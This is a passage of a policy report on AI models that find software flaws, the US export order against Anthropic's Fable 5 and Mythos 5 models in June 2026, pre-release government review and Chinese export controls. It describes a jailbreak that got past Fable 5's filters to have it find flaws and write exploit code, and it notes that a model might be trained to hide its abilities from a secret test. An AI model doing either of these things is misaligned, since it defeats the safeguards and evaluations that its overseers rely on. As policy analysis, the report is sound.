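|---|---|---|
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, 2017) | 87 | 51 |
| 30% (hypothetical) | 70 | 17 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50 | 3 |

Intelligence agencies may lose less than the table suggests, because they can use the same models to find replacements. They would then have less reason to hoard exploits for years and more reason to use them quickly. That would weaken the case for keeping flaws secret under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since a flaw that others will soon find is less useful to the agency holding it and puts the public at greater risk.

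The process may also be too slow. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that officials could take days or weeks to decide on one flaw. She thought much of that work was now "out the window", because they could not meet often enough to consider flaws that models found in seconds.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone has patched it. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but the company gave technical details only for some that had already been patched. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that models are finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

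CyberScoop reports that in July 2026 Will Loucks, an official at the US Office of the National Cyber Director, said the number of known flaws had risen sharply over the past two years and attackers were exploiting them sooner. That trend began well before Mythos, so models as capable as Mythos cannot explain all of it.

Besides the $100 million in free use of its model, Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. Participants can use the free access to write patches as well as to find flaws, but open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, still have to read each patch before accepting it.

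A long list of reported but unpatched flaws is also a stockpile, even if everyone holding it means well. Anyone who stole it would gain much the same thing the Shadow Brokers took from the NSA. China's government may also learn of some of the flaws lawfully, because its 48-hour rule requires companies that supply network products there to tell the ministry about any flaw in them, including one that an American model found.

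By mid-2026 defenders had not seen the flood of attacks that many expected. Michael Daniel, who runs a threat-sharing association for security companies, told CyberScoop that his members saw attackers using AI to work faster and on a slightly larger scale. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, AI-assisted campaigns had so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for network defenders, still recommends effective security controls as the best protection.

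Defenders were using the models too. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, reports that the British government was using them to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover. But the advantage of early access is brief. CyberScoop cites an AISI estimate that open and foreign models were four to seven months behind the American frontier.

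## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Until June 2026, Anthropic alone chose which outsiders could use its strongest hacking models. On 9 June it released two more models of the same class as Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used and went on general release.

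Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtained a licence, and Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The US government had never used export law to stop people from using an AI model before.

### From Thursday night to Friday night

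On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources from both sides.

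The release itself had not surprised the government. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given officials the date several times and nobody had objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company's side says a caller at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but would not say what it was. The formal letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

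Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the text from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, unless they were permanent residents.

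Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone, including the Americans the letter still allowed to use the models. Its older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, set out the administration's case the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that gave users of the consumer model the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's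 export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. After more testing, it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

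Katie Moussouris, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions for security research, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

Fable 5's filters are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A request to find a flaw in a program could come from the program's owner or from an intruder, so Anthropic blocked such requests along with plainly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. It also blocked a wide range of requests that were probably innocent, which it called a safety margin. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique reached a borderline task that the filters blocked only out of caution. Thousands of hours of testing had not found the worst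 kind of bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

Sacks argued that a safeguard had failed, and Anthropic argued that the failure had given nobody anything new. These claims can both be true. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, describes the underlying policy choice. A government can restrict a model only when it adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or whenever it has a sensitive ability. The first test is a form of foreign availability test, and it requires detailed knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to apply and lets officials act without waiting for proof of danger, which might come too late, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

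On the evidence available, Anthropic's case about this particular bypass is stronger than the government's. Anthropic ran its own tests and had a lot of revenue at stake, but Moussouris read the same report and agreed with it. The government's best argument is that waiting was risky, because if outsiders had found one gap within days of release, they might find a worse one. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends stopping access first and judging the technical merits later. That is a good reason for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for a ban with no end date.

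Officials also gave reasons largely unrelated to Amazon's report. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Semafor, citing a single source, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.

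These problems need different remedies. A better filter on Fable 5 would not secure a government network or shut out a spy who already had access to Mythos, so Anthropic could not tell from the stated reasons what would end the ban.

Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the export order. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greeted the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company. Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's measures, in separate cases that did not concern the export order. A federal judge ruled in August that the measures were illegal punishment for criticism (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal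 and baseless'*). A divided appeals panel later upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

### The letter and the two provisions behind it

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without a public rule. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip firms to stop sales to China, but the letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the earlier letters to chip firms concerned specific customers and often preceded a public restriction.

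Such letters also get less scrutiny than licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter did not go through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick first cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will use or receive it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on it. A worldwide requirement has some logic, since a Russian officer can open an account through a company in a friendly country, but the letter made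 no exception even for allied governments.

The second was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had first followed the interagency and public notice process in the next paragraph of that section (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had tested competing models against the same standard, and requested answers by 26 June.

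Both provisions apply only if someone is exporting a controlled item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had promised not to enforce 4E091, the one list entry written for weights, so that entry could not support the order.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Exporting means sending an item abroad or releasing technology or source code to a foreigner, but a customer in Paris who queries Fable 5 receives only its answers.

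In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the cloud industry relies on them. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal something about the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 does not see its weights or design.

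The House seemed to share this reading in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of listed American technology. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, so the vote is not conclusive, but it suggests that many in Congress thought Commerce still lacked the power it used in June.

Commerce's most promising reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. The argument is that if someone can effectively copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, giving them access to the model counts as releasing it.

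Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export rule does not cover. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

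The comparison applies only within the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. It therefore helps a foreign student in Boston more than a bank in Paris, which would have to rely on the advisory opinions.

Harvard Law Review also argues that Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was on general release. This argument looks weaker, because customers could use Fable 5 but could not obtain or pass on a copy, and Mythos 5 was not on general release. It would still have embarrassed the government. If using a model does not count as receiving it, there was no export to control, and if it does, the public had already received Fable 5 before the letter arrived.

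### Answers as controlled technology

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offers a theory that avoids the problem of access. He points out that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and that some of a model's answers might meet that definition. The model certainly releases its answers to whoever asked for them.

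The intrusion-software entries, for example, control technology for developing such software, so a model's answer explaining how to build an exploit that defeats a phone's protections might need a licence, just as an engineer's email would. An answer that helps a manufacturer fix a reported flaw might not need one, because of the 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure. Most of what Fable 5 produced, such as essays and spreadsheets, would clearly fall outside the definition.

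That makes the theory a poor match for Lutnick's letter, which named two models and covered every foreigner but did not say which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone to develop. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are only potential technology. Rozenshtein also recognises the gap. He thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. Whether the filters could be trusted was the point in dispute.

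Commerce's order was easiest to defend legally as it applied to the weights, because giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic direct access to them probably is a release of technology. But this was also the least useful part of the order. A rule limited to weights would not have affected ordinary customers, and it would have locked out some of the people best able to repair the filters. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. Later analyses, written with knowledge of which provisions Lutnick had cited, are more sceptical.

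Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but those powers may not be a better fit. They come from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress has barred the president from using to restrict "informational materials".

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government over it in Washington on 23 June. Some of the company's programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so part of its team would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Fable 5 had been available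 for just over three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so a judge might have doubted that the company had come to depend on it so completely.

Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

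Legion also argued in its complaint, on speech grounds, that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which Congress had protected from the emergency powers act to keep ideas moving across borders. But Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. Legion's position also differed from Daniel Bernstein's in the 1990s, because Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, while Legion wanted to keep using someone else's product.

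No court decided these legal questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. As in Bernstein's case, the government eased its controls before the courts settled whether they were lawful. Commerce can therefore make the same claim about hosted access again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to cite.

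### Protests from defenders and allies

On 14 June about 80 security executives and researchers published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised it, and nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories asked the government to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future.

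The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good at finding flaws" but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. These claims are in tension, because if other models do the job nearly as well, defenders lost little by switching for a few weeks. Anthropic itself also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. The signatories were more convincing about the precedent. The behaviour that alarmed officials was close to ordinary defensive work, so developers who wanted to avoid a similar letter would have reason to make their models refuse such work.

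Allies lost access along with everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, was still evaluating the models when it lost access. The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that "a foreign government" had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, called the order a "wake-up call", and some members of the European Parliament spoke of an American "kill switch".

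These were the reactions of individual politicians, not official government responses. The European Commission and Canada had published plans for greater technological independence in June, before Lutnick's letter, so the order did not prompt those plans, though it was a vivid example in their favor.

### The terms of release

Anthropic's technical staff met or spoke to officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners". He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Anthropic described the listed organisations only as American operators and defenders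 of critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

Fable 5, which was meant for the public and had more safeguards, stayed under export control for four more days. The department had first released the version with fewer safeguards, to users it had approved. Lutnick relied more on who the customers were than on the filters.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

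Anthropic published a fuller list of commitments, promising designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. Most of this extended work it was already doing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Such a finding would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the old safeguards were weak enough to justify a worldwide ban.

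Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. A bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials had no such scale in June, and they are not required to use this one.

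Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noticed. If it collects this information, it could comply with another order by cutting off only foreign nationals. American customers would keep their access, which would remove much of the domestic pressure that helped end this order quickly.

### What eighteen days of control achieved

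The order stopped access within hours. Phil Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP once copies had spread abroad, and Commerce could not have recalled downloaded model weights. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but the servers that run a hosted model are one. Customers never receive the model itself, which made the order effective in practice but legally weak.

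The order also produced a stricter filter and firmer promises of co-operation. Anthropic might have agreed to both without a worldwide shutdown, since it was already sharing models with the government before release. The effect on other companies may last longer. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

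There is no public evidence that the order prevented an attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the abilities described in Amazon's report could have used another model while the order was in force. One official had said the reason for the ban was to strengthen the government's own networks, but the government has not shown that it used the 18 days to do so.

Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks by the testing centre. He would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. The evaluation is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials compared Fable 5 with its rivals, had evidence of a China-linked intruder, or finished the evaluation before Lutnick signed the letter.

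## Government review of new models and China's draft controls, June to December 2026

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary procedure for the government to test developers' strongest models for hacking ability before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", implying a stricter review, since drug makers need the FDA's approval before selling a new medicine.

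### From secret test to trusted partners

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the procedure. Security agencies design a classified benchmark to test models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

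Anthropic's Project Glasswing had also given some defenders early access, but Anthropic had picked them itself. The length of the government's early access was disputed until the order was issued. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order sets no time limit on the next stage, when only trusted partners have the model. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the tests go badly.

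Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still use its export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the order.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it will have early access to models that can find zero-days, and it also uses zero-days to break into foreign computers. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model during the review, but leaves their content to the framework. If those rules are loose, the agency could collect flaws for a month before defenders start looking for them.

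The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to co-ordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It could help with the shortage of people to check and fix the flaws that models find. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in the 2027 financial year. The report also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and threats would attract attackers.

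### GPT-5.6 goes to a vetted few

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework for these reviews, but the government influenced a major release before then. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, attributes the decision to pressure from the administration.

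On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore both limiting their newest models to customers acceptable to the government. Anthropic did so under threat of penalties, and OpenAI did so because officials had asked.

Critics on the right and left concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto preapproval regime and cited both companies' models as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached a similar conclusion.

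Commerce stopped Fable 5 with export law, which it could have done even if Trump had never signed the order. GPT-5.6 is better evidence because no public legal order required OpenAI to hold it back. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor to switch off its best models, and it could not know what would follow a refusal. Companies also had contracts to consider. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology firms pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, while members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

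Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. That gives some protection to a developer willing to sue, but Anthropic did not sue over a formal order whose legal basis was doubtful, and a company that has only agreed to a request has even less to challenge.

A real licensing system would be easier on developers in some ways. An exporter who applies to BIS can appeal a refusal, and Congress can count how many applications the bureau refuses. OpenAI was more like the encryption firms that negotiated with the NSA before applying. The concessions those firms made never appeared in the approval statistics.

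The critics are right about how the government handled these two releases, but they have less evidence about the finished framework, because no developer is publicly known to have refused a review and suffered for it. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. That description fits the events of June better than calling the policy a licensing system.

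### The case for a voluntary test

The Commerce Department's testing centre has shown that voluntary testing can work. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the centre access to models before release since 2024, and other large developers have since agreed to do the same. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that the government can get what it needs through voluntary testing. It fears that if officials had the power to block a model, they could demand political concessions, for example by asking a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

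That danger would remain even without the formal power. An official who can threaten an export order or the loss of a contract can demand the same concession by phone, and outsiders may not hear of it.

The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary system will leave gaps if major developers stay away, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data.

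There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities or to fall just short of the threshold. Publishing the tests might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous, or which it knows how to carry out. But these reasons don't apply to the rest of the procedure, such as the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

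The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check them. NIST, the government's standards institute, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. At present the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Adding an assessor would take up time in a 30-day review, though these centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.

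### A framework nobody outside could read

The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from large technology companies.

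Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that the review would cover the best models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

The exemption for open models looks backwards on security grounds. Developers cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, so testing before release matters more for open models than for hosted ones. The exemption does have practical reasons behind it. Open models were still less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Testing only American open models might slow their release without affecting their Chinese competitors. The case for the exemption weakens as open models improve, and they were already only months behind the best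 closed ones.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, explains that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews, so the biggest companies knew the rules while their competitors had to guess. If the reported exemption is correct, developers of open models have less to fear from the review than the letter suggests. But the report relies on three anonymous sources, and developers need firmer confirmation that they are exempt before they plan products around it.

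The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model was released. If the framework delayed such tests until after the American review, or banned them, the institute would lose much of its early warning.

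### Chips that Chinese companies use from a distance

In November BIS tightened controls on the computers that train AI models. Companies headquartered in China need a licence to buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. BIS put the rule into effect on 19 November without waiting for comments, which it invited until January 2027.

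Anyone who sends the chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers Chinese-owned subsidiaries elsewhere. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already served them have 90 days to get one or risk losing future supplies. BIS exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

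According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. BIS adds together the performance of data centres that work as one.

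A Chinese developer using all 760 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's entry for model weights. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the rule will hinder Chinese developers who want to train large models abroad much more than hackers who want to use finished ones.

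The November rule also avoided the legal question raised by BIS's order against Anthropic. BIS did not have to claim that remote use of a computer is an export, because the chip itself crosses a border and BIS already had power over that shipment. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let BIS control remote use directly, but the November rule already reaches some of the same customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals contestable.

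The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it. The removal included 4E091, the entry for model weights, so the US control list no longer has an entry written for them.

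### China's draft list

China was meanwhile drafting controls on the technology behind its own models. In July, regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights while still letting them use the models online, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. In August, Webster (2026) warned in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping's praise of open source should not be taken as a decision against restricting it, because Xi had called for security and control in the same speech.

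China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to it, in their joint Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the others are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

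A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the plan in Xinhua's question-and-answer article *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministries would ban exports of 14 technologies, including the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of another 26, including the use of AI to help find vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure and government systems, and that it would be dangerous in the hands of criminals or other non-state groups.

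In the library website example, finding the missing check would be vulnerability discovery, and writing the script that copies borrowers' records might be malicious code generation. The library's engineers would want both from the same model, because the script proves that the flaw is real. The spokesperson did not explain how the rules would treat a general model that can do either. Wassenaar members had a similar problem when they tried to describe intrusion software in 2013.

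Other entries depend on the data used to train a model. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Both terms come from China's data security law. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban also covers AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Outsiders would find it hard to apply a test based on training data because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights everything it was trained on, but the developer, who must seek permission, does know.

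The spokesperson said that most of the proposed entries have specific technical thresholds and that the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology. That distinction is clear for solar panels but less so for software, because a software product may contain the listed technology.

### Online use, local copies and open release

China's draft controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves the country. A foreign company can use a restricted Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface without this counting as an export. The controls also exclude small versions that run on the customer's own device. Installing the full model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a Chinese company that uses its own cloud there can get an automatic permit.

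Companies that want to publish a restricted AI technology as open source can also get an automatic permit, which the spokesperson said would come almost as soon as they reported the export. Technology that is already public is exempt. These terms are much milder than the limits on downloads that regulators had discussed in July. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) shows that in October Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was still offering a new model for anyone to download.

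Still, a company has to report before it publishes, and the government can stop granting permits automatically. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a comment piece, argues that the proposal is a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it does not plan to now. The United States has generally left publication out of its export rules, partly because courts had begun to treat source code as speech.

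The ministries did not wait for the final list before collecting information. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register in these cases:

- they transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- they license it for use abroad
- a foreign party becomes the owner or controller of the company or person that holds it
- the commerce ministry tells them to

The third case would give officials advance notice of a foreign takeover of a Chinese start-up, which also worried them in July. The last case resembles the American is-informed letter, but it requires registration rather than a licence. Exporters must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

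By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to publish their models and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. As *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so its registration formalized what was already happening. Registration took no more than six days, but a less prominent company might wait longer.

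### What each government chose to control

| | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use over the internet | Stopped for two models in June; now voluntary review before release | Not controlled |
| Publishing weights | Outside export rules; reportedly exempt from review | Automatic permit for restricted technology |
| Sending unpublished weights abroad | No specific list entry since 19 November | Permission or ban if the technology is listed |
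| Hacking ability | Secret NSA test | Ban on malicious code generation; limits on finding flaws |
| Renting chips abroad | Chip exporters need a licence above a threshold | Easier terms for Chinese firms' own centres |

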